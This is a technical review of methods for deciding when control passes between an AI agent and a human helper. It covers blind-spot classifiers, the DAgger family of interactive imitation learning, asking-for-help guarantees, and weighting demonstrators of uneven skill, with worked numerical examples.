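Simulator data are easier to collect than demonstrations, so simply pooling the two would distort the result. Suppose the program has 9,000 states from the simulator, 30% of them labelled as human blind spots, and 1,000 from the demonstrations, 20% of them labelled as agent blind spots. In the pooled data, 27% of states are human blind spots and only 2% are agent blind spots, so a classifier trained on them would learn that the agent is almost never wrong.

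Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate the real proportions instead. Let h, a and n be the shares of the real world that consist of human blind spots, agent blind spots and states where either could drive. The simulator is assumed to contain the states in h and n, and the demonstration world those in a and n. This gives three equations:

h / (h + n) = 0.3

a / (a + n) = 0.2

h + a + n = 1

The first equation gives h = (0.3 / 0.7) n, or about 0.429n, and the second gives a = (0.2 / 0.8) n = 0.25n. Substituting both into the third gives 1.679n = 1, so n is about 59.6%, h about 25.5% and a about 14.9%. Both kinds of blind spot are rarer than in the data they came from, because each world leaves out the states that are difficult only for the other driver.

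The program then repeats examples until the training data match these proportions. It trains two random forests on this data, one for the agent's blind spots and one for the human's.

The equations assume that the demonstration world has no human blind spots, so slips in the demonstrations do not fit them. The program labels the states where slips occur as human blind spots when it trains the classifiers, but the calculation above counts them as states where either the human or the agent could drive.

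### The hand-off rule

At every step on the real road, the two forests estimate the probability that the current state is a blind spot for the agent (p_a) and for the human (p_h). The agent drives if p_a ≤ p_h, and otherwise the human drives. The following probabilities are invented.

| Situation | p_a | p_h | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cars only | 0.02 | 0.05 | agent |
| Truck alongside | 0.03 | 0.60 | agent |
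| Ambulance behind | 0.70 | 0.05 | human |
| Truck alongside, ambulance behind | 0.70 | 0.60 | human |

In the last row, the rule hands control to a driver who will probably fail, because it has no option to slow down or stop. It also compares only probabilities, so a small risk of a fatal crash counts for less than a larger risk of a scratched bumper. Because the rule doesn't penalize switching, control could pass back and forth at every step while the two estimates are close.

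Switching control does have drawbacks when real people are involved. *ROVE* (2026), which studies people who intervene while humanoid robots handle objects, cites evidence that a mismatch at takeover can cause sudden jumps in the robot's gestures and worse performance afterwards. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe their rule as a simple one for testing the blind-spot models, and mention alternatives such as minimising the number of hand-offs.

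The agent hands over control rather than learning to handle ambulances itself because locating a blind spot takes much less data than learning a correct policy, and because some agents cannot represent the correct policy at all.

### Catcher and the highway

The experiments used two simulated tasks. One is a version of Catcher in which the agent has to catch all the fruit, which varies in colour and size. The simulator contains red and blue fruit of a single size, so the agent learns to ignore size. The human practises only with blue fruit, which can be small or large.

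| | Small fruit | Large fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | either can play | human only |
| Red | agent only | outside the experience of both |

In the highway task, the agent's blind spots are states with ambulances nearby, and the human's are states with trucks nearby. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared their rule with the agent alone, the human alone and an "optimal" hand-off. The hand-off program practised in the real-world version of each task and used Q-learning to learn whether to follow the agent's or the human's policy in each state. Unlike the rule, it had real-world rewards to learn from.

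The rule earned nearly as much reward as the optimal hand-off in both tasks, and much more than the agent or the human alone. This held when Ramakrishnan and colleagues varied the agent's share of the blind spots while keeping the total fixed. On the highway, the best achievable reward fell when there were more ambulances, because sometimes neither policy had a safe move available.

With few demonstrations, the rule fell short of the optimal hand-off, but it caught up with more. The version without feature selection did no better than the human alone in either task, regardless of the amount of data.

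Ramakrishnan and colleagues then made the simulated human sometimes choose random actions on the highway. The rule's reward fell as these errors became more frequent, but it now did better than the "optimal" hand-off. The optimal hand-off could be beaten because it had been trained with a human who made no random errors. In that training, either driver was good enough on an ordinary road, so the hand-off did not learn to favor the agent there.

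Suppose either the human or the agent could drive in 60% of states, the optimal hand-off gives half of these to the human, and she errs in 20% of that half. Her errors then affect 6% of all steps. The rule avoids them by giving those states to the agent. The baseline was therefore optimal only for a team whose human did not make these errors. If Ramakrishnan and colleagues had retrained it with the error-prone human, it should have matched or beaten the rule.

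### The simulated driver

The "human" in all of these experiments was itself a Q-learning program with a linear model, in which a feature's weight changes only when that feature is present. Its training included no trucks, so its truck weights kept their starting values. If these were zero, as is common, trucks had no effect on how it drove.

The logistic regression that cloned the program had no trucks to learn from either, so it would also predict a driver who ignores trucks. That was right for the program but would probably be wrong for a person. The driver in the example avoids trucks because she notices them and feels uneasy. She might hang back beside one and lose some time, while her clone would drive on as if the lane were empty. The system would mark these states as human blind spots because of crashes she would not have caused. It might then give control to the agent when a truck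 was alongside and an ambulance behind, although she would have been slow but safe.

All the simulator labels for the human depend on this forecast, so the experiments tested it under unusually favourable conditions. They do show that the rest of the procedure works if the forecast is good.

### When the other assumptions fail

Because the agent is assumed to be optimal in the simulator, errors it learned there can be counted as the human's. Suppose it has learned to follow ordinary cars too closely. Every simulator state is still labeled safe for the agent, and the driver's longer following distance counts as a mistake under the agent's Q-values. In the demonstrations, she also disagrees with the agent when no missing feature is present, which counts against her again. A badly trained agent would therefore get more control rather than less. The same would happen with an agent that is optimal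 in the simulator if the simulated brakes worked better than real ones.

Judging a student's actions by their long-term value makes the teacher's own skill less critical. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) studies a "teacher" policy that supervises a learning "student" policy and may be mediocre. In the paper's example, the student tries to overtake a slow car, while the teacher would stay behind it. If the teacher takes over whenever the two disagree, the car never overtakes. Xue and colleagues instead let the teacher intervene only if the student's action would lower the expected return by more than ε, assuming the teacher drives from then on.

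They prove that the combined policy earns at least J_teacher − (1 − β)ε / (1 − γ), where J_teacher is what the teacher would earn alone, β measures how often the teacher intervenes, and γ is the discount factor. With β = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the combined policy can fall at most 8 points below the teacher alone. The guarantee does not require the teacher to be optimal, and the student can end up better than the teacher. If the teacher instead intervenes at every disagreement, the possible loss in their bound grows with 1 / (1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for this γ, compared with 100 for 1 / (1 − γ).

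The 2019 method already uses a value gap in the simulator, but it has no values for the demonstrations, so it uses disagreement there instead. Xue and colleagues used trained policies as teachers. A program could estimate the Q-values of these policies by running them, which is much harder to do with a person.

The labels may not reveal a blind spot that the agent and driver share. If neither slows down for a school bus with flashing lights, for example, their actions match, so the program labels the state as safe for both, and more demonstrations of the same kind would strengthen the error. Ramakrishnan and colleagues state that their method does not handle joint blind spots. The truck and ambulance case is easier to detect, since both forests may correctly estimate a high risk. An engineer could then make the car slow down whenever both estimates exceed a threshold.

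Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that relying on mismatches makes the method cautious. Unsafe actions are generally a subset of suboptimal ones, so a program that predicts every mismatch will tend to overestimate the blind spots. This is a good argument when the alternative to the agent is a perfect helper, as in their 2018 paper. If the helper is fallible, overestimating the agent's risk hands control to someone who may be worse.

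The estimated proportions depend on how people collected the data. In the worked example, 20% of demonstration states were agent blind spots. That figure would be too high if the driver had spent her session near a hospital to meet more ambulances. If the true figure for roads like hers were 2%, the same equations would put agent blind spots at 1.4% of the real world rather than 14.9%. Deliberately recording rare events is sensible when demonstrations are few, but it breaks the assumption that the demonstrations and the real world have matching proportions. The program would overestimate the frequency of ambulances about tenfold and give the driver too much control.

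The agent also needs features that correlate with its blind spots. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a detector that recognises 30% of ambulances, and conclude that the agent could hand over control in those cases. But when the driver pulls over for an ambulance that the detector misses, there is a mismatch without a missing feature, so the labelling rule marks the state as a human blind spot. If she pulled over for 100 ambulances, the rule would correctly assign the error to the agent 30 times and wrongly assign it to her 70 times. A weak detector can therefore train the system to take control from the driver when she is right.

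This is harder with camera images, which don't come with a list of on/off features. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest building a library of high-level features, such as car detectors, from trained neural networks.

### Tests with real people and learned features

Matheson reported in 2019 that the next step was to combine the approach with training and testing real cars and robots, using human feedback. No published test of the 2019 hand-off rule appears to have used either a real person as the second driver or features learned from images, though later research covers parts of the problem.

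Some methods learn whom to put in charge from results rather than from mismatches. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) presents an algorithm whose average extra loss per step, compared with the best possible switching, shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. The algorithm has to learn while the team is at work, which means sometimes putting the wrong driver in charge. The proof assumes that each driver's behaviour stays the same however often control switches. The paper notes that people often violate this assumption, and leaves tests on a real driving system to future work.

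*Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems* (2023) describes a manager program that chooses between a human driver and an automated one when either may fail to detect something on the road. The manager learns from rewards, and the paper assumes that both drivers are attentive and ready to take over. *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024) trains such a manager to intervene as rarely as possible and tests it in simulated driving.

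*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* reports evidence from real people on whether a program can distinguish blind spots from slips. Participants had two minutes to memorise a menu of three dishes, then made 25 dishes from it in a mock kitchen, looking briefly at the menu after every five. The salt and sugar looked identical, which gave everyone the same two blind spots. About 24% of the 2,420 recorded actions were errors, and about 70% of these errors were unrelated to salt or sugar.

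The model identified exactly the right pair of blind spots from one person's actions about 30% of the time. A random guess would be right 0.2% of the time, since there are 470 ways to choose up to three of the kitchen's 14 ingredient locations. When the researchers fixed the rate of slips at 1%, the model performed very poorly because it again treated random errors as blind spots. Unlike the 2019 method, the model had access to the correct action at every step, so its 30% is an optimistic estimate of how well a program could find a driver's blind spots from demonstrations alone.

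Teegavarapu and colleagues give a reason to be careful with simulated humans in general. They ranked six learning algorithms by how well each did with four real people on two simulated tasks, then repeated the ranking with programs in place of the people. A program that intervened when the robot stopped making progress produced the same ranking as the real people. Programs that intervened at random, or whenever a single action was bad enough, matched that ranking less closely. The comparison covered only six algorithms, and the successful program's settings were tuned on data from real people, but the results still suggest that a method that works best with one simulated human may not work best with a person.

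In their recordings, people's corrections were often worse than the actions of a well-trained policy, but many differed from the robot's final policy simply because there was more than one good solution, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. The 2019 rule would wrongly label each of these harmless differences as someone's blind spot.

In *SAPS* (2026), the person and the robot act together instead of taking turns. The system blends an operator's commands with the output of a large pretrained robot model. Fourteen people used it in simulation and 13 on a real robot. They succeeded significantly more often than the model did alone, and intervened for less than half of the task time. The operator decides when to intervene, so these results do not show whether a program could have predicted the operator's mistakes.

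The largest relevant data set comes from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 recordings of drivers or safety testers taking control from an automated system, mostly over navigation, lane changes or obstacles. They assume that people sometimes take over too late or unnecessarily. For the six seconds before each takeover, their program generates alternatives to what the car did. Some are the driver's correction, moved earlier in steps of half a second, and others are variations on the car's plans. The alternatives are needed because correcting earlier is not always better. On a sharply curved ramp, for example, some of the shifted paths left the drivable area.

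A neural network scores these paths using features that the car's own model learned from its cameras and laser scanner. If the best path scores clearly higher than the recorded one, it becomes the new training target. In scenes reconstructed from real recordings, retraining on these targets raised the car's success rate from 70.87% to 81.60%, while copying the drivers directly raised it only to 75.30%. Ren and colleagues thus used both data from real drivers and learned features, and got better results by not assuming that the drivers were right. But they used the takeovers to improve the car's driving offline, and did not estimate where the drivers would fail.

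## Deciding when to ask for help

The 2019 hand-off rule used demonstrations to forecast how the driver would act, but an agent often has no demonstrations from its helper. A robot may leave the factory before anyone knows who will supervise it, and its helper may be an unfamiliar operator in a control room or a commercial AI system that the robot can query but not inspect. The agent then has to decide when to ask for help using only its own experience.

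### Yielding and requesting control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) calls this problem "Learning to Yield and Request Control" (YRC). A novice agent has mastered its training tasks and now faces unfamiliar ones, which an expert can do well. At every step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or the expert acts, based on the current state and whatever the novice computes while choosing its own action. Control can pass back and forth between them. Designers must build the policy without access to the expert or the new tasks.

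Each step of expert control has a price:

r = R(s, a) − α · R̄ if the expert acts, and r = R(s, a) if the novice acts

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward, and R̄ is the average reward per step that the expert earns when it does the new tasks alone. The user sets α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert receives about zero reward.

In an invented example, a run lasts 50 steps. The expert alone earns 10 points, so R̄ is 0.2, and the novice alone earns 4. A good coordination policy gives the expert the ten hardest steps and earns 9 points before any penalty for using the expert.

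| Who acts | Return at α = 0 | Return at α = 0.5 | Return at α = 1 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Expert only | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Expert for ten steps | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Always asking beats never asking only if α is below 0.6. Because users will differ in how heavily they penalize help, Danesh and colleagues plot the return against α and use the area under the curve as the score. The penalty depends only on the number of steps, so ten one-step requests count the same as one ten-step request. They may be equivalent for a program, but a person would find the ten interruptions much worse.

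### Rehearsing with a weakened copy

A typical coordination policy hands control to the expert when the novice's confidence falls below a threshold. Neither the new tasks nor the real expert is available for testing different thresholds, so Danesh and colleagues choose one using a simulation in which the agent plays the expert.

| Role | In use | In rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | new tasks | training tasks |
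| Expert | the real expert | the finished agent |
| Novice | the finished agent | a weakened copy of the agent |

They weaken the copy by giving it half the usual training in the games and 10 demonstrations instead of 100 in the robot tasks. The copy then does 64 practice runs, which show how its confidence varies. The program takes every tenth percentile of these confidence values as a candidate threshold, tries each one in the rehearsal, and keeps the one with the best score.

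For a faithful rehearsal, the copy should do as badly on the training tasks as the finished agent will do on the new ones, so designers need to estimate how the agent will perform on the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues accepted a loose match, in which the copy could earn up to five times what the agent earned on the new tasks, but no more than half of what the agent earned on its training tasks. They excluded environments where they could not achieve even this, and they note that rehearsal worked poorly in many of those. The published results therefore come from settings that favour the method.

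Rehearsal may also prepare the agent for the wrong kind of failure. A half-trained copy fails because it lacks practice, and it probably hesitates as it fails. But an agent can also fail because it has never encountered something, such as an ambulance, and then it may not hesitate at all.

### Random requests and the gap to the oracle

Danesh and colleagues built YRC-Bench to compare methods across 19 environments (three grid mazes, 11 video games and five simulated robot tasks). They tested 23 methods and more than 2,600 coordination policies, and all the experts were programs.

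Five of the approaches measure confidence from the scores the novice gives its possible actions. Another uses Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns a compact region around familiar inputs and treats anything outside it as new. The simplest asks for help at random, with a fixed probability chosen during the rehearsal.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and random requests beat more sophisticated methods in several. A random rule can get the amount of help right but not the timing, so where it does as well as a confidence threshold, the novice's confidence is of little use for predicting when the novice is about to fail. Counting first places is a crude measure, since a tiny difference can decide which method ranks first, but the counts don't support using any one method as a default.

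Danesh and colleagues also trained an oracle by reinforcement learning on the new tasks, with the real expert present. Ordinary methods came close to it in two of the mazes and one video game. In all five robot tasks, even the worst version of the oracle outperformed them. When packing pairs of objects into boxes, that version scored 0.83 and the best ordinary method scored 0.73. In the other four tasks, the oracle's lead was at least 21% and reached 40% in stacking blocks into a pyramid.

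To find the cause of the gap, they replaced one part of the process at a time. Choosing among the same candidate policies under real test conditions, rather than in rehearsal, helped little in most environments. Using the oracle's candidates instead brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that rules with a single threshold are too simple. But the oracle's candidates also came from training on the new tasks, so the comparison does not show whether a more complex rule would help without that training.

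Versions of the oracle that received the raw observation did better in 15 of the 19 environments than versions that received only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone does not acquire information about its own uncertainty that is easy to extract.

### Why confidence can fail in a blind spot

Suppose that on an empty road, the car's network gives a score of 6 to staying in lane, 2 to moving left and 1 to moving right. The usual way to turn such scores into probabilities is the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all three exponentials:

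e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹) ≈ 97.6%

Now an ambulance comes up behind the car. If the trained network gives ambulances no weight, the scores are still 6, 2 and 1, and the network still assigns a 97.6% probability to staying. Other common measures of confidence, such as the entropy and the gap between the two highest probabilities, depend on the same three scores, so they do not change either. A threshold above 97.6% would make the car ask for help here, but also on every empty road.

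Training several networks and measuring their disagreement helps only if the networks respond differently to the ambulance. They might if training left the weights on ambulances at their random initial values, but they won't if every network has learned to ignore the signal.

A novelty detector that examines the raw image could notice the ambulance, unless the car's sensors cannot distinguish it from a large white car. But the detector could also react to the red trees from the highway experiment, which were new but irrelevant. Deep SVDD did clearly worse than the confidence measures in 10 of the 19 environments. Its implementation may partly explain this, since the appendix describes a rule that hands control to the expert when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which would happen in familiar states.

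### One threshold or two

Interactive imitation learning is an easier case because the expert is available during training. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that DAgger queries the expert constantly, which quickly exhausts a human driver. Their algorithm, SafeDAgger, adds a second network that predicts whether the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a threshold τ. If so, the expert drives, and only these states are added to the training data. The expert in their racing simulator was a rule-based program.

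The second network can be much simpler than the first. Zhang and Cho suggest that it might only need to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one. But it learns from a record of the expert's past actions, which an agent in the YRC problem lacks.

SafeDAgger uses the same threshold to start and end the expert's turn, so control can switch back and forth rapidly when the predicted difference stays near it. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) calculate how much of a person's time this takes. If each switch to or from the expert takes L units of time and each action takes one, ten interventions of two actions take 20L + 20 units, while two interventions of ten actions take 4L + 20. With L = 5, the totals are 120 and 40 units, although the expert performs 20 actions in both cases.

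LazyDAgger therefore uses two thresholds. The person takes over when the predicted difference exceeds the higher one and gives control back only when it falls below the lower one. If the difference over seven steps is 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.4, a single threshold of 1 makes control change hands six times. Adding a lower threshold of 0.5 for giving control back reduces this to two. The person is in control for longer but is interrupted once instead of three times.

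The algorithm also uses better information to decide when to return control to the agent. While the person is driving, it can measure the difference between her action and the one the agent would have taken, instead of predicting it. SafeDAgger keeps relying on its prediction and sometimes ends an intervention too early.

In three simulated running tasks, LazyDAgger reduced the number of switches between robot and supervisor control by 79%, 56% and 46%. In one task this reduced the supervisor's burden however long a switch took, but in the other two it did so only if a switch took longer than 4.3 or 7.6 actions. The benefit was clearer when a person helped a real robot smooth, align and fold fabric, with ten attempts per method.

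| Method | Successes | Switches in total | Human actions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, no help | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger's rule | 2 of 10 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger's rule | 8 of 10 | 21 | 43 |

Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot never asked for help, although its action was far from what the person would have done. SafeDAgger's rule failed this way three times. Both methods decide when to ask in the same way. LazyDAgger's second threshold only improves how an intervention ends, so it could not prevent these errors.

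### Novelty, risk and a budget

A difference in actions can also be harmless, such as when a gripper moves through open space. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaces the predicted difference with two other triggers.

The robot calls the person when a situation is either novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much actions vary among several policies, each trained on a different sample of the person's data. The risk measure is meant to catch situations that are familiar but difficult, such as bringing a spoon close to someone's mouth, which novelty alone would miss. Risk is defined as 1 minus a Q-value for the probability of reaching the goal, with earlier success counting for more. The robot takes over again when its action is close to the person's and its estimated risk is below the median for the states it has visited, a much stricter threshold than the one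 for requesting help.

Users can state a budget, such as requests in 1% of steps, instead of setting these thresholds by hand. The program then sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of the values it has recorded so far. Because either trigger can fire, the total can approach twice the budget. In a simulated task of threading a ring onto a peg, novelty led to requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. The budget roughly fixes how often the robot asks, regardless of its skill, so a user who guesses wrong will get too many requests or too few.

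After training with ThriftyDAgger on this task, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help. It succeeded in 57 after training with HG-DAgger, in which the person watches and decides when to intervene, 48 with LazyDAgger and 24 with SafeDAgger. Removing either trigger from ThriftyDAgger reduced its successes to 49. ThriftyDAgger also collected about twice as many human actions per training run as HG-DAgger, which may explain part of its lead.

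Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once. When the robots used a method that has them ask for help, the people also played a memory game between requests.

| Method | Requests or interventions | Tasks completed by the robots | Pairs found in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

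With HG-DAgger, the participants only had to watch the robots, but they still achieved less than with ThriftyDAgger. Hoque and colleagues think that keeping track of three robots at once was too difficult. This is a good reason to let the agent ask for help, even though it doesn't always judge correctly when it needs it.

### Switching rules in 2026

*AutoIntervene* uses one threshold for passing control from a two-armed robot to a human operator and another for passing it back. The system stores the camera images and actions from all its training runs. Before the robot carries out a short sequence of actions, the system finds stored moments with similar images and checks whether the actions match too. After several poor matches in a row, it passes control to the operator. While she works, the policy keeps proposing actions in the background, and it gets control back after several good matches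 in a row.

The two directions need different thresholds because the program searches a different part of the memory for each. While the policy is in control, the program compares the policy's proposals only with the next stretch of the task. After a person has intervened, the task may have jumped ahead, so the program searches the whole memory. It sets both pairs of thresholds from successful demonstrations kept out of training, and sets them again each time the policy changes.

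LazyDAgger's idea also applies when control passes between two programs. *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteRLT, in which a large pretrained robot model does most of a task and small specialist policies do the delicate parts. A specialist takes over as soon as a selector network picks it. On the physical robot, it keeps control until the selector picks a different controller three times in a row, or just once after 30 control steps have passed. The robot picked up a connector and plugged it in on 23 of 35 attempts, compared with 3 of 35 for the general model alone. Much of that gain must come from the specialists' extra training, and no experiment removed the asymmetric rule to measure its contribution. In simulation, letting the outgoing controller finish its planned actions before the switch lowered success from 91.5% to 86.2%, and a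 person needs far longer than that delay to take over.

All these rules depend on an estimate of the agent's reliability, and *Physical AI* notes that a request is only as good as the estimates behind its threshold. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) monitors progress on the task instead of estimating the policy's reliability. A separate pretrained model estimates from the camera images how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot calls for help if progress drops sharply over a short period, as when it lets go of an object, or stalls over a longer one, as when it keeps missing a grasp.

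The tests covered four simulated tasks, with 150 runs of each. Each score averaged the share of failures the method caught and the share of successes it left alone. At its most accurate setting, the method scored at least 0.96 on every task, and no rival method had a higher best score on any of them. A robot that is confident but stuck would still get help, which a confidence threshold cannot ensure. But the signal comes only after something has gone wrong, which is acceptable when a robot drops a block but too late when a car has blocked an ambulance.

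### A guarantee that depends on the mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study irreversible errors. In each round, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the overall probability of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs. Small risks therefore compound, and an agent with a 99.9% chance of safety per round has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

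In general, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must provably either keep asking in a fixed share of rounds forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that standard online learning methods could learn when mistakes are harmless, there is an algorithm for which the share of rounds spent asking and the amount by which the agent does worse than the mentor both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent asks when it is considering an action that it has not seen the mentor take on a sufficiently similar input.

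This rule requires that if the mentor's action was safe for one input, it is nearly as safe for similar inputs. This assumption fails for a car that cannot distinguish an ambulance from a white car.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it implies safety only if the mentor's answers are safe. Suppose a mentor causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 rounds on average. Over 10,000 rounds, she has about a 37% chance of avoiding one, and an agent that matches her perfectly has the same chance. Experimental work often makes a similar assumption about the mentor without a theorem. Zhu and colleagues allow for supervisors who intervene late, but they still assign a cost of zero to everything the supervisor does once she is in control.

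### How much a person adds

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was more accurate to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were better than the AI at the task also seem to have been better at judging when to overrule it.

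In most of these experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the experiments do not directly test a system that passes control back and forth. They are still evidence against assuming that adding a person always helps. A rule that detects only where the agent is weak does not check whether the person would do better. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts at the ring task with a person on call, but that person knew how to do the task.

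A driver also needs time to respond to a request for help. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulated self-driving car that occasionally asked them to take over when there was no emergency. The median response took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car covers about 140 metres in the median time and nearly 800 metres in the longest. These times end when the driver takes the controls, which may be before she has understood the traffic around her. Treating L as a constant in the calculations above is therefore a simplification, and using an average would hide the slow responses that cause the most danger.

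Driverless taxis can avoid some of this problem by asking for information instead of handing over control. *Fleet response* (Waymo, 2024) describes how Waymo's cars contact a remote employee when a situation is unclear, for example when traffic cones make it hard to tell which lane is open. The employee sees the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. The car still drives itself and can reject the suggestion. A slow answer then delays the car without causing a loss of control, provided that the car can wait safely and has detected that it needs to ask.

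## Learning from demonstrators of uneven skill

Waymo can choose and train the people who answer its cars' questions, but anyone who needs thousands of demonstrations usually has to accept recordings from beginners as well as experts. A policy cloned from the whole collection learns the beginners' errors along with the experts' skill.

### What weaker demonstrations do to a policy

Mandlekar and colleagues made this problem easier to study in 2021 with robomimic, a collection of human demonstrations for robot arms. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, used a mixed-skill part of it, in which two "better", two "okay" and two "worse" operators recorded 300 demonstrations of moving a can to the correct bin. A learning method that allows for human error succeeded 21% more often on these data, in relative terms, than ordinary behaviour cloning.

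Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, compared training on strong and weak demonstrations. They took one run from each of three programs that control a simulated hopping robot. The runs earned 3,457, 2,121 and 216 points. Policies trained on the worst run did badly, and policies trained on all three runs did worse than policies trained on the best run alone.

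Demonstrators' average score can be a poor guide to how useful their recordings are. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) cloned two sets of demonstrations for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently on a pad. Non-expert players averaged 173 points, and a mediocre program averaged 113. The policy cloned from the program scored 164, while the one cloned from the people scored −75. The people played a version with continuous controls, which may account for some of the gap. Shah and colleagues also note that people's recordings are harder to learn from because their errors are irregular and they use several different strategies.

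### When good demonstrators disagree

Suppose one person always picks up a mug by its handle and another always by its rim. Either grasp is still possible during the arm's first five steps. At each of these steps, a policy cloned from both people aims for the handle or the rim with 50% probability each, regardless of its previous choices. The chance that it aims for the same one all five times is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%. Otherwise it switches between them, which neither person did.

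A policy that remembers recent states can continue with the technique it began. Sagheb and Losey tested one that uses the last five states, and their figures imply that it did about 5% better than plain cloning on the can task. Memory doesn't help with a second problem: when operators use different techniques, there are fewer examples of each. If six operators use six techniques, 300 demonstrations provide only 50 examples of each.

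One response is to filter the data for consistency. Hejna and colleagues (2025), whose work Sagheb and Losey cite, use mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the action:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the action before the state is known, and H(A | S) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. An even split between grasping the handle and grasping the rim leaves one bit of uncertainty, and removing either person's recordings reduces it to zero. But this measure does not show which grasp is better, and a beginner who knocks the mug over in the same way every time also looks consistent. An engineer needs evidence about results to identify that beginner. Chen and colleagues (2025), also cited by Sagheb and Losey, get some of this evidence from the robot's own attempts at the task.

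Discarding whole recordings can waste good material, because a person may do most of a task well and then fumble the end. Sojib, Ghattas and Begum (2025), in *Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning*, look for bad segments instead. Their method first uses behaviour cloning to find inconsistent demonstrations. It then splits the task into subtasks, measures how far each segment lies from the typical features of its subtask, relative to their usual spread, and treats the most distant segments as bad. This would catch an occasional fumble, but it could also flag an unusually skilful move, and it would miss a fumble that most people make.

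### Estimating how skilled each person is

ILEED, introduced by Beliaev and colleagues in 2022, keeps all the data but gives more weight to people in the situations they handle well. It weights each recorded action in proportion to ρᵢ(s), the estimated skill of demonstrator i in state s.

Suppose two drivers, Ana and Ben, each record ten moments beside a truck, where the right action is to stay in lane.

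| Driver | Stay | Move left | Move right | Estimated skill beside trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.1 |

A policy cloned from the pooled data stays in lane 60% of the time. With the skill weights, it stays in lane (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3) / 10, or 84%, of the time. Ben may be the better driver near an ambulance, and the weights can reverse there.

The program estimates these weights together with the policy, much as Dawid and Skene's method estimates the reliability of labels together with the true answers. A driver whose actions fit the shared policy gets more weight, which pulls the policy further towards that driver. This works for Ben because his actions look random, but if he moved left nine times out of ten, he would look as skilled as Ana.

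Beliaev and Pedarsani's own method, IRLEED, addresses this case by distinguishing two ways of being a poor demonstrator. It uses inverse reinforcement learning and models demonstrator i as choosing actions with probability

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s, a))

The Q-values come from the reward the person seems to pursue, which is the true reward plus a personal deviation εᵢ. A small deviation means high accuracy. The precision βᵢ measures how reliably the person picks the action they consider best.

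Suppose staying in lane is worth 2 and moving left is worth 1. Ana judges both correctly, and with a precision of 3 she stays 95% of the time. With a precision of 1, she would stay 73% of the time. Ben also has a precision of 3 but thinks that moving left is worth 3, so he moves left 95% of the time. ILEED cannot represent someone like Ben, who is precise but inaccurate, because it assumes that every demonstrator pursues the true reward.

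But IRLEED still has to determine which of the two is wrong. It could fit a separate reward to each driver and learn nothing shared, so Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large deviations from the shared reward. With only Ana and Ben, minimising the total squared deviation puts the shared reward halfway between theirs, where staying and moving left are worth the same. A third driver would shift it towards whichever of the two they agreed with. More precise drivers also have more influence on the shared reward, even when their own rewards are wrong.

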